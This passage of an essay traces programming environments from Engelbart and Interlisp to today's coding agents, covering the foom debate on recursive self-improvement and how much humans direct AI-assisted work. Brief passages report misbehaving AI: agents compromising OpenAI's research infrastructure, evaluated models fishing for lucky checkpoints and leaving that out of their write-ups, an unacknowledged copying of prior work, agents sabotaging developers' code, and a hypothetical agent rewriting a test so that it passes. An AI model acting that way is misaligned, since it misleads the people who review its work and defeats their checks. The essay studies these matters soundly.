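The word "integrated" came into use when the separate tools began to depend on each other. By 1972, the programmer's assistant and BBN-LISP were so intertwined that Teitelman found it artificial to separate them and presented them as "one integrated system". The editor used the spelling corrector, the spelling corrector used names that the assistant had recorded, and undo worked on all of them. In *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), Teitelman and Masinter put integration first among the qualities that made Interlisp unique. By 1983,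 the Xerox collection *Papers on Interlisp-D* referred to "integrated programming environments" as a general category that included environments for other languages.

The change makes sense, because interaction was no longer distinctive once most programmers had their own screens. Programming systems still differed in whether the editor, compiler and debugger shared information about a program. These papers trace the change at one group of laboratories, and the full phrase "integrated development environment" may have reached the software industry by another route.

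### What the environments left out

Engelbart's laboratory wanted to keep the reasoning behind a program in the same linked files as the program. Most later environments handled code well but left the reasons for it to separate documents, meetings and people's memories. A programmer can now find every use of a function in a second without knowing why somebody wrote it. Decades later, *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again* returned to this problem in the hope that an assistant could record the reasons behind a design with less effort than the record is worth.

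Methods and training also received less attention than tools. The Interlisp papers are mainly about what the system should do for the programmer, whereas Engelbart wanted a group to redesign its ways of working along with its tools, and to study the result. Teitelman did come close to Engelbart's claim that tools for handling symbols shape thinking. In a 1960s passage that his memoir quotes, he argued that the environment largely determines which problems a programmer can and will want to tackle.

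The largest omission was people who weren't programmers. Engelbart planned to start with programmers and then move on to a general system called CAUG-I, pronounced "cog-one". It would give people in almost any field a basic set of tools for organizing their arguments, plans and files, and a second set for building further tools to suit their own problems and habits. Kay had a similar ambition for Smalltalk. He wanted children to use it, and he expected ordinary users to do most of the work of tailoring their own software.

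Programming environments mostly stayed with programmers, who were unusually well placed to improve them because they could write a better tool when they disliked one. People in other professions, such as attorneys, usually have to wait for someone else to do it.

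## Whether better tools speed up the making of better tools

Programmers can use a tool they have just improved to build the next one. Engelbart designed his research program around this advantage, a strategy he later called bootstrapping. If every improvement makes the next one easier, progress might speed up. People who study AI now disagree about how much it could speed up.

### The loop in the 1962 plan

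Not long before he wrote the 1962 report, Engelbart would have recommended trained test subjects, controlled experiments and detailed records. He changed his mind partly because he saw how much the researchers could gain from their own results. They were developing tools for people who, like them, dealt with complex intellectual problems.

The plan had four steps:

1. Four to six people borrow methods from programming, psychology, industrial engineering and other fields, and build simple aids for writing and changing symbols.
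2. They use each aid in their own work as soon as it runs, even if it is rough. Engelbart compared these early tools to scaffolding that people climb quickly for a better view. He thought the view might make some of their first ideas obsolete.
3. They use the improved tools to build more difficult ones. Part of the group watches the whole effort and suggests where to work next.
4. Once programmers are clearly more effective, the program splits in two. One group goes on making tools for all the researchers, with the best equipment a laboratory can get. The other turns the results into systems that outsiders can afford and use, starting with other programmers.

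For example, the group might write a program that finds errors in other programs. The group would then need less time to write a program that searches code, and the search program would help it rewrite the error finder.

In the fictional demonstration in Engelbart's report, a researcher named Joe uses his improved methods of organizing arguments to improve those same methods. He estimates that three people working together with these aids are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without them. Because Engelbart invented Joe, this estimate shows only what Engelbart hoped for.

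Engelbart's laboratory used NLS to write NLS for years, but he never published a measure of how much one round of improvement sped up the next. From 1974, work for outsiders increasingly displaced work on the researchers' own tools. Once the staff gave up their fast displays, they were building new tools with worse equipment than before.

### A, B and C activities

Engelbart later applied the idea to whole organizations by dividing their work into three kinds. The A activity is the organization's ordinary business, the B activity improves how it does that business, and the C activity improves the B activity.

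At an airline, A activity is flying passengers. B activity is finding a faster way to board them. C activity is teaching the teams that look for such improvements to run better trials, so that they stop adopting changes that don't work.

Engelbart held that B activity alone improves performance modestly, and that an organization needs C activity to improve at a rapidly increasing rate. The claim is hard to check because the benefits of C activity are two steps removed from the work that earns money. If the airline's planes leave on time next year, the cause might be the better trials, the new boarding method or mild weather.

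The three kinds of work form a loop only when an improvement also helps the people who make improvements. A better program for analyzing boarding trials helps the people who design boarding methods and the people who improve such programs, while a faster way to board passengers does not help the people who design boarding methods. Engelbart chose computer tools partly because many of them are useful to the people who make them.

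### Hanson's imaginary company

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Engelbart as a test case in a debate on their blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Their posts and some of the comments appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

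Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one type aids another if people use the first when improving the second. These relationships can form a circle. When the circle is short and the help is strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought that most storms soon end, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

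Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions pushing them through such a storm. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

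Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying to set off runaway improvement in tools. He had seen early that computer tools were unusually good at improving each other, had known in detail what they would look like, and had then led a skilled team for years. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. But if the conditions for such runaway improvement had ever existed, they seemed to exist in Menlo Park.

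Hanson observed that the tools Engelbart's team built did not seem to make its members radically productive, even at improving their tools. He doubted that Engelbart had just missed a few key ideas, and thought that traveling through time to see modern software would not have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

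Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, but ARPA supported the laboratory until 1977. This slightly strengthens Hanson's argument, because the team had more time to pull ahead than he thought. The laboratory was a good test of whether tools improve tools quickly, but because Engelbart made his results public and lost staff to Xerox, it was a poor test of whether a secretive company could keep the gains to itself.

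### Yudkowsky's reply and the 10 percent

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop lacked the recursivity that a self-improving AI would have. By recursivity he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. In one post he suggested that a computer might give a person a 10 percent advantage on various problems, including some problems in building computers. But people would still do most of the work, and a mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice". He added that the result might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

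Hanson objected in the comments. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, since many innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately improve.

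Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking of computers as a way to enhance intelligence, and had meant 10 percent as a generous estimate. He agreed that a computer makes someone far more productive at some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he argued that only gains people can reinvest in better tools matter to a runaway process, and he did not think gains in office work counted. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, though he admitted he did not know.

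Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a measurement. Hanson's figure would surely be larger for the computer industry as a whole, because nobody could lay out a processor with billions of transistors by hand. Yudkowsky's doubt is more reasonable for a single laboratory that improved a text editor and bought its computers from someone else.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", posted on November 26, 2008. He thought Engelbart had mistakenly imagined users as capable as himself and had underestimated how much thinking happens in parts of the mind that people cannot observe. If writing consists mostly of finding good sentences and arguments, a better way to move text around helps with only a small part of it. Yudkowsky supposed that Engelbart had overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. An expected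 gain of 20 percent would then be only 2 percent.

A small team also depends on progress made elsewhere. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work adds only 0.5 percent to its overall pace. In a post the next day, he wrote that Engelbart could not have started a runaway process even if he had made his own chips and electricity.

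Yudkowsky had read only the beginning of the 1962 report when he formed this view, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines. His typewriter example covers only the "one-pass" improvement, so it does not refute Engelbart, who expected a larger gain from the new methods that would follow. However, Engelbart had no figures for that gain.

### How gains could add up

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to follow. The numbers here are only an illustration. A team's first improvement raises its productivity by *g* percentage points, compared with where it started. That gain makes possible a second gain of *r* times *g*, the second makes possible a third that is *r* times as large again, and so on:

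total gain = *g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + *r*³*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1

With a first gain of 10 points, the totals depend heavily on *r*:

| Value of *r* | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 21 | 159.4 | None |

After two rounds, a team with *r* at 0.9 has gained 19 points and a team with *r* at 1.1 has gained 21, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. But the first team will never gain more than 100 points in total, while the second team's gains have no limit. It is therefore hard to tell from a team's early results whether its gains have a ceiling.

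Yudkowsky used the same idea but called it *k*, after the term in nuclear physics for the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. A chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1. His example was a compiler that optimizes its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, it might use the extra speed to find more optimizations and become 24 percent faster, then 24.8 percent, but never more than 25 percent. In the formula, *g* is 20 and *r* is 0.2. Yudkowsky put Engelbart's *r* far below 1. He thought it could exceed 1 for an AI that redesigned its own way of thinking, because each gain would improve the mind looking for the next one.

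Hanson did not give a value for *r*, but his posts imply that it is low for a small team working alone and higher for a whole economy in which toolmakers constantly use each other's improvements. He saw no good reason to expect a team of AIs to be an exception. So both men thought that Engelbart's team had an *r* below 1, but they disagreed about whether AI would change that.

The model leaves out how long each round takes. A team with *r* at 1.1 would improve too slowly to cause alarm if each round took twenty years. The model also keeps *r* constant, although people tend to make the easiest improvements first. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a 50 percent boost leads to a further 10 percent and then to 1 percent, so *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Nor does the model include copying by competitors or the team's dependence on supplies it cannot make for itself, such as chips.

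### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies now run a loop of this kind, using their models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, published by June 2026, that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code it merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems.

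Writing code eight times as fast speeds up research by less than a factor of eight when coding is only part of the work. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, AI that makes coding eight times as fast cuts those 20 hours to two and a half. The week's work then takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast.

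OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It reports that by mid-August, the median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. For every eight-hour day a person in the research organization worked, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days. Before June, agents had worked less than people did. Researchers wrote more code, and experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025.

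OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably will not keep up with these figures. Its researchers also had much more computing power than before, which alone would let them run more experiments. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they do badly take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

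OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The agents' work grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of it. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

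The new tools also interrupted the work. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used in training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused, for two weeks, one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Such interruptions lower *r*, because part of each gain goes into making the tools safe to use.

Both companies sell the agents they describe, so they have an interest in reporting impressive figures. A larger problem is that the figures mostly count activity. They support the claim that AI has given researchers a sizable first gain, but they don't measure how much of that gain carries over into the next round of tool-making.

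### A test of whether AI can do the research alone

Epoch AI tested something closer to Yudkowsky's idea, an AI that improves AI without human involvement. Owen and Bye reported the first results of this evaluation, called InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialized AI chips and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

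Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and excluded improvements due to luck, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which raises the odds of getting a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to do well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A person would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

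Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. None of these models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper's text, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

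Owen and Bye set a high standard by comparing the models with a human idea that had succeeded, since many human research ideas fail. They have tested only one innovation so far, and they expect scores to change because recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. Another post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. According to the post, agents make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify, but in much research it is not. Engelbart started with programmers partly because their results are easy to check.

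The limits may not last long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

None of this gives a value for *r*. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate over runaway AI progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. One could give similar research teams successive generations of a model and compare how much each team improves the next generation. Gains that shrank with every generation would suggest a ceiling.

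### The person's place in the loop

In Engelbart's loop, people carry much of the gain from one round to the next. They learn better methods along with better tools, then use both to plan the next improvement. This makes the loop slow, because people need time to learn and every new member has to start from the beginning. It also means whoever directs the next round should understand more than before.

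In the AI companies' loop, much of the gain is in the model itself, which a company can train once and run as many copies. Researchers may also learn a great deal, but the loop does not depend on it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Clark thinks each version of Claude could eventually build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

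Yudkowsky's main objection to Engelbart applies less when the tools are AI agents, because an agent, unlike a mouse, can write part of its successor. Hanson's point about small teams still partly holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a loop in which agents help build their successors, and both companies still rely on many people.

Some of the help that OpenAI's researchers used to get from each other now comes from agents. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher whose agent repairs an experiment gets back to work sooner, but may not learn why it failed. Engelbart proposed measuring how quickly someone can understand an unfamiliar program and find its flaws. This would help show whether researchers are improving too, but OpenAI's published figures cover only code,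 experiments and agents' working time.

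## AI assistants in programming and who directs the work

An agent that repairs a researcher's failed experiment decides where to look, what to try and when to stop. These decisions belong to what Engelbart called the executive role. Programming assistants took them over in stages, which are easiest to see in one small repair.

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more. A programmer has written a test, a short program that checks another program. The test places an order for exactly $50 and checks that shipping is free, but it fails because the shop charges $6. One symbol in the shop's code is wrong, so the code waives the charge only on totals above $50 instead of totals of $50 or more.

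### One repair with three tools

A completion tool suggests code at the cursor. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub Copilot made these suggestions using Codex, a language model that OpenAI had adapted to source code. Codex generated code to insert based on the open file, related files and file names. Programmers could look through several suggestions and edit the one they chose like any other code.

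For the shop, the programmer reads the test's message, works out that the shipping rule is wrong, and finds and deletes the line. The tool proposes a new line, which the programmer checks and accepts before running the test again. The programmer has directed all the work, including the one line the tool wrote. Checking a suggestion can still take longer than typing the code by hand. Sarkar and colleagues mention a developer who accepted the plausible name "accessTokenSecret" where the program needed "accessSecret", and then had to hunt for the resulting bug.

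The programmer pastes the test's message into a chat assistant beside the editor and asks what is wrong. The assistant explains that 50 is not greater than 50 and shows a corrected line, which the programmer can apply. Engelbart counted understanding the situation as executive work, so a little of the executive role has now moved to the machine. The programmer still decides whether to believe the explanation and what to do next.

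A programmer needs to give a coding agent only the goal. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, defines such an agent as a language model in a loop that can read and write files and run commands and tests, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, write that these tools became mainstream after Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Other examples are GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenCode and a newer OpenAI product also called Codex.

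Told to fix the failing shipping test, an agent might do the following:

1. It runs the test and reads the message.
2. It searches for the code that calculates shipping and corrects the comparison.
3. It runs all the shop's tests and finds that another one now fails, because the program that emails receipts has its own copy of the old rule.
4. It makes the receipt program use the corrected rule and runs the tests again. They all pass.
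5. It shows the programmer a summary and the changed lines.

The agent chose the steps and changed its plan when a new problem appeared. It could also have made the first test pass by rewriting it to expect a $6 charge. The repair would then have appeared to succeed, and only someone who knew what the shop had promised would have noticed the mistake. Executive roles are nested, so a person who lets the agent direct the repair still has to decide what result is correct.

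| Tool | What the person does | What the machine does | Who holds the executive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Diagnoses the fault, finds the line, checks the suggestion, runs the test | Writes the line | The person |
| Chat | Asks, judges the answer, applies the change, runs the test | Explains the fault and proposes a change | Mostly the person |
| Agent | Sets the goal, accepts or rejects the result | Diagnoses, edits, tests and tries again | The person for the goal, the agent for the repair |

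### Joe and the Clerk

In his 1962 report, Engelbart already imagined a computer directing part of a person's work. This happens near the end of the report's fictional demonstration, when the researcher Joe wants a name and definition for a new category.

Joe starts the process and tells the computer which description to work from. The computer then shows him a series of questions, choosing each based on his earlier answers. For one, he marks a point on a line between two adjectives. After a little over a minute, the computer displays two suggested names, a chain of associations to help him remember the new name, a list of similar categories and a definition that it can use later. Joe does not need to know the rules of the analysis. He tells his visitor that "it is actually the computer that is now in the executive seat".

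Joe's group calls its computer the Clerk, as Engelbart called the architect's computer at the start of the report. Someone who adds a statement to an argument can have the Clerk look for inconsistency and redundancy, point out weaknesses in the statement and trace its effects on the rest of the argument. The computer now also adds labels to help people find their way around, which people once did for the computer, and Engelbart remarks that the roles "have reversed a little".

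Joe comes closest to describing an agent when he compares his system to an inventor's workshop with a helper who can follow complicated procedures but not take a larger view. The helper carries out every step he can. When one is too hard, he gives the inventor enough information to do it and then continues. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) similarly describes agents consulting a person when they need expertise. The person has to absorb the context quickly, because an unanswered question can hold up several agents.

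Joe adds that the inventor's step may lie in the middle of a routine that neither he nor the helper needs to understand as a whole. This fits poorly with Engelbart's definition of augmentation, which includes understanding. Engelbart might have replied that the inventor must understand the problem but can leave the procedure to the helper. That works as long as the procedure is sound. In Joe's world, specialists design the procedures in advance and supply instructions and design data with them.

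The main difference between Joe's computer and an agent is that Joe's computer directs a procedure that people wrote and needs his judgment every few seconds, while an agent makes up its own procedure for each task and may work for hours without asking anything. Engelbart foresaw that a machine could direct part of a task, but in his example a person had planned how it would do so.

### What people have compared the tools to

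When AI code completion was new, people explained it by comparing it to search, compilation or pair programming. Sarkar and colleagues examined these comparisons and found each inadequate.

Searching the web for code, like prompting an AI assistant, begins with a request in ordinary language and often returns code that nearly fits. But a search also turns up discussions, alternatives and usually the origin of the code, while the AI tools of 2022 returned only text to insert. Agents that can search the web have narrowed this gap.

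A compiler, like an AI assistant, lets a programmer work at a higher level and leave the details to a machine. But a compiler gives the same result each time, and programmers can rely on it almost completely, so they rarely need to read its output. With an AI assistant, they had to check the code, so they still had to know the language it was in. Requests to an assistant also vary much more than programs do, from a few sentences about a whole application to a step-by-step description of one calculation.

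In pair programming, two people share a computer. The driver types while the navigator thinks about the overall approach. GitHub advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer", but its users could not remain navigators because they had to keep checking individual lines. Several studies also attribute the benefits of pair programming to the partners having to explain their decisions aloud, which Copilot did not require. The comparison suits an agent better because an agent can do all of the driver's work.

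Some programmers wanted to write the code themselves and have the computer check it. Sarkar and colleagues quote one commenter who asked why the computer was writing code and leaving people to catch the mistakes. "I need a nitpicker that's smarter than a linter," the commenter wrote. A linter is a program that flags suspicious code. The commenter was asking for something very like Engelbart's Clerk.

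The software designer Geoffrey Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, objected to the whole idea of an AI partner. He took his argument from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who asked how a computer should help a pilot avoid collisions. A copilot would shout at the pilot to turn, but Weiser preferred a cockpit that made the pilot so aware of nearby aircraft that hitting one would be as unlikely as walking into a wall. A head-up display (HUD) similarly keeps the pilot aware by showing flight information on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight.

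Litt's everyday example is a spelling checker, which underlines a mistake without starting a conversation about it. For programming, he suggests sometimes asking AI to build a tool that shows how a program behaves instead of asking it to fix the bug. He did this with an interpreter for the language Prolog. The shop's programmer could ask for a chart of the shipping charge against the order total. The line would stay at $6 for an order of exactly $50 and fall to zero just above it, and the chart might reveal other errors that nobody had thought to test for.

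Litt suggests delegating routine work and giving experts better displays for exceptional work. Pilots, for example, leave straight and level flight to the autopilot, but they want good instruments when a flock of birds has stopped the engines. But people cannot always tell which kind of work they have. The shipping error, for instance, looked routine until the same rule turned up in the receipts.

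Litt credits Weiser with the main idea, but his argument also has a documented link to Engelbart because he recommends Carter and Nielsen's 2017 essay for further reading. In October 2025 Litt offered another comparison, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, saying he wanted to feel like a surgeon who walks into a prepared operating room. While he eats lunch or sleeps, agents write guides to the relevant code, fix clearly specified errors and attempt a big change. He studies the attempt and often discards it. A surgeon has a large staff but still performs the operation, so this comparison keeps the programmer closer to the code than "manager" does.

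### Development environments for directing agents

Most IDEs are designed for a person who types the code. In *A New Generation of Intelligent Development Environments*, Marron (2024) proposed an IDE for a programmer who acts as a manager or curator and directs agents.

One of Marron's examples shows how such an environment could help a person choose between two programs without reading them. A programmer asks for the "max pair" of two lists and gives one example, in which the lists 1, 2 and 2, 3 should produce 2, 3. An agent writes two programs. One takes the largest number from each list, and the other matches the numbers by position and returns the pair with the largest sum. Both pass the example, so the environment looks for lists that give different results. Given 1, 5 and 9, 2, for instance, one program returns 5, 9 and the other returns 1, 9. Even a customer who cannot program can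 then say which answer is right.

In *Beyond the IDE*, the programmer Kent Beck argues that programmers need new environments because they now spend their time differently. They used to edit for hours and review for minutes, he writes, and agents have reversed this. Syntax coloring and word completion are then little help, because people mainly need to see what changed and why. Beck describes Ona, a browser-based product in which people start with several agents and open an editor only if they want one. Ona sponsored the post, so his praise of the product deserves some suspicion, but his argument about time does not depend on that praise.

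Cursor shows the same change within one product. It began as a version of a Microsoft editor, but the investor Albert Wenger writes on his blog Continuations that it now has a whole section for working with agents that looks nothing like a traditional IDE. Wenger expects agents to hide source code as compilers once hid machine code. He wants an environment that keeps a history of what people intended and helps them check whether the software does it. The difference Sarkar and colleagues found between assistants and compilers is a problem for Wenger's expectation. A compiler starts from precise text, while a request for "free shipping over $50" does not settle what happens at exactly $50, and an agent may guess.

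Some programmers now direct several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly did so. On average, participants estimated that they did 45.3 percent of their coding with several AI sessions running, 48.6 percent with one and 6.1 percent without AI. They typically ran three sessions at a time. They often started another session to avoid waiting for the first, then failed to notice that an agent had stalled or forgot which one was working on what.

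Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. It plans tasks around their dependencies, logs what each agent does and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With ParallelPilot, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool reduced the bookkeeping in the executive role, as Engelbart had also hoped to do, but it did not make the agents' work easier to judge.

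Engelbart described a computer that monitored the person using it. Joe's computer recorded how he worked and sometimes interrupted him with questions. He spent about five minutes of every hour reviewing the results, which he said often led him to change his plans for the next hour. ParallelPilot helps people keep track of their agents, but it was not designed to help them improve their own methods in this way.

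In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to help developers understand their projects. Their interface keeps a graph of the project on screen, arranged by what each part does, and updates it as the project changes. They had 16 developers complete three tasks that built on each other, some with the graph and others with only a chat window. They concluded that the graph can help people understand a project and stay mentally involved in overseeing the agent. The graph resembles the changeable views that Engelbart wanted for documents, and it serves some of the same purposes as Litt's head-up display.

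AI agents also need interfaces. According to Monperrus, GPT-4 solved about 1.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, when given only retrieved pieces of code. SWE-agent raised this to about 12.5 percent by giving a model commands designed for finding and editing files. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that software itself should change so that machines can operate it directly. Engelbart's 1962 figure showed the interface between a person and an artifact, but here it lies between two artifacts.

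Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. In *Forecasting Developer Environments with GenAI*, Kula, Baltes and colleagues (2026) report on a four-day meeting of 33 experts. Some thought the basic tasks would stay the same, but at a higher level of abstraction. Others expected a new way of building software, including programs that people generate on demand and throw away.

### How close programmers should stay to the code

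Monperrus makes one of the strongest cases for less human involvement in code, arguing that people should stop reviewing most changes before they become part of a program. He writes that human reviewers often miss deep logical errors and cannot keep up with agents, so they approve whatever looks right. He proposes that independent agents review routine changes and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

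Long and colleagues cite an experiment that supports Monperrus's low opinion of human review, though he ran none himself. In that study of more than 100 developers, 94 percent failed to notice when an agent sabotaged their code, and 56 percent accepted malicious code after an explicit warning. These figures do not show that agents would do better, and Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the same security flaws that a similar model tends to write. He suggests using several different models and training reviewers to say when they don't know.

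The argument for staying close to the work is that people otherwise lose the understanding they need to direct it. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 11 students each worked for 20 minutes with Copilot Chat and 20 minutes with Cursor's agent, using one tool on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar program. Students made the changes themselves when using chat, but with the agent their attention shifted to describing what they wanted the application to do and then trying it.

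| Share of requests or checks | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about the application's behavior, own project | 33% | 90% |
| Requests about the application's behavior, unfamiliar program | 28% | 72% |
| Rounds of checking that included reading code, own project | 73% | 29% |
| Rounds of checking that included reading code, unfamiliar program | 62% | 34% |

Students looked at the running application in 83 percent of rounds with the agent and 47 percent with chat. This is a sensible way to check behavior, but it catches errors only in what the person thinks to try. Someone who placed a $50 order and saw free shipping at checkout would not learn that the emailed receipt still listed a $6 charge.

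The students also wore headsets that recorded their brain activity, and the readings suggested more mental effort with the agent. Schutz and colleagues attribute this to supervisory control, the human factors term for instructing and monitoring an automated system. They did not test the difference statistically, and the headsets record a noisier signal than laboratory equipment. The students may also have needed more than 20 minutes to get used to supervising the agent.

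Experienced users still do the work at the top of the hierarchy themselves. Ververs and colleagues analyzed what four well-known programmers, including Willison, wrote about working with agents in 2025. All four set the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything, and made the architectural decisions themselves. Agents could draft specifications and suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide. When the researchers surveyed a wider group in 2026, people were still accountable for the results, but agents were involved in much more of the work.

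Reading code is not always the best way to understand a program. With Marron's two lists, a person learns more from an input on which the programs disagree than from reading many lines of code. Reading matters most when nobody knows what else to check, as with the forgotten receipts. Programmers who stop reading code may also become less able to read it when it matters.

### Whether H-LAM/T needs another term

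An agent is an artifact, but it also does some of what H-LAM/T assigns to the person. It interprets ordinary language and can follow written methods, such as the instructions many developers keep for it in an AGENTS.md file. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and argues that agency gives AI systems abilities that passive ones lack. According to *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), software engineers have begun to treat agents as team members rather than isolated tools.

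The argument for a new term is that "artifact" covers both pencils and agents, but an agent, unlike a pencil, can misunderstand a request and spend an hour on the wrong problem. People need to know whether an agent has understood the goal and whether its account of its own work is true, and calling it an "artifact" does not convey that.

Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, offered one such term. They call a system that performs all or part of a cognitive process a "cog", and they expect cogs to work with people as peers. They measure the balance between the two with an augmentation factor:

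augmentation factor = cognitive work done by the cog / cognitive work done by the person

A factor above 1 means the cog does more of the work than the person. Fulbright and Walters did not give a general way to measure cognitive work, and even with one, the factor would be a poor guide to augmentation in Engelbart's sense. If a person and a cog each do 50 units, the factor is 1. If the person then does 10 and the cog 90, the factor rises to 9, although the total is the same and the person probably understands less. Fulbright and Walters recognize that the factor stops making sense when the person does nothing.

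They also write that nobody expected Engelbart's artifacts to do high-level thinking, but the computer that analyzes what a concept means to Joe is at least a partial exception.

The main counterargument comes from their own model. They sort the work of a person and a cog into Engelbart's three kinds of process, and the shipping repair can be sorted the same way. The programmer's decision about what to promise customers is a human process, the agent's editing and testing are artifact processes, and the repair as a whole is composite. Engelbart required only that an artifact process run without human intervention, and he set no limit on its complexity.

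A separate term would also be hard to apply consistently, because the same language model can both complete a line of code and run as an agent. The two uses differ in the loop around the model and in how much the person lets it decide. Switching between them would therefore add or remove a component of the system even though the model stayed the same.

The counterargument is stronger, but Engelbart's three kinds of process show only who carries out each step, not who chooses it. Joe's naming process and an ordinary search for a document are both composite, although the computer directs the first and the person directs the second. Engelbart had already separated executive capabilities from those that do the work directly, so his framework can record the difference if it also specifies who holds the executive role in each composite process. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*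 makes a similar distinction when it describes an orchestrator that decides the order of work and controls the quality checks but writes no code.

The note may have to change during a task. The survey *AI Agentic Programming* (2025) proposes workflows in which control passes back and forth between the person and the agent. The agent would have to accept interruptions without losing track of the work. If an agent made the shipping test pass by rewriting it to expect a $6 charge, such notes would help explain the failure by showing whether the programmer had kept the decision about what the test should check or had handed it to the agent along with the repair.

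## Whether the digital part belongs to the person

Engelbart treated a person and their tools as one system, but he kept them in separate domains and never wrote that a tool was part of the person. Others have since gone further, and it is easy to mistake their claims for his:

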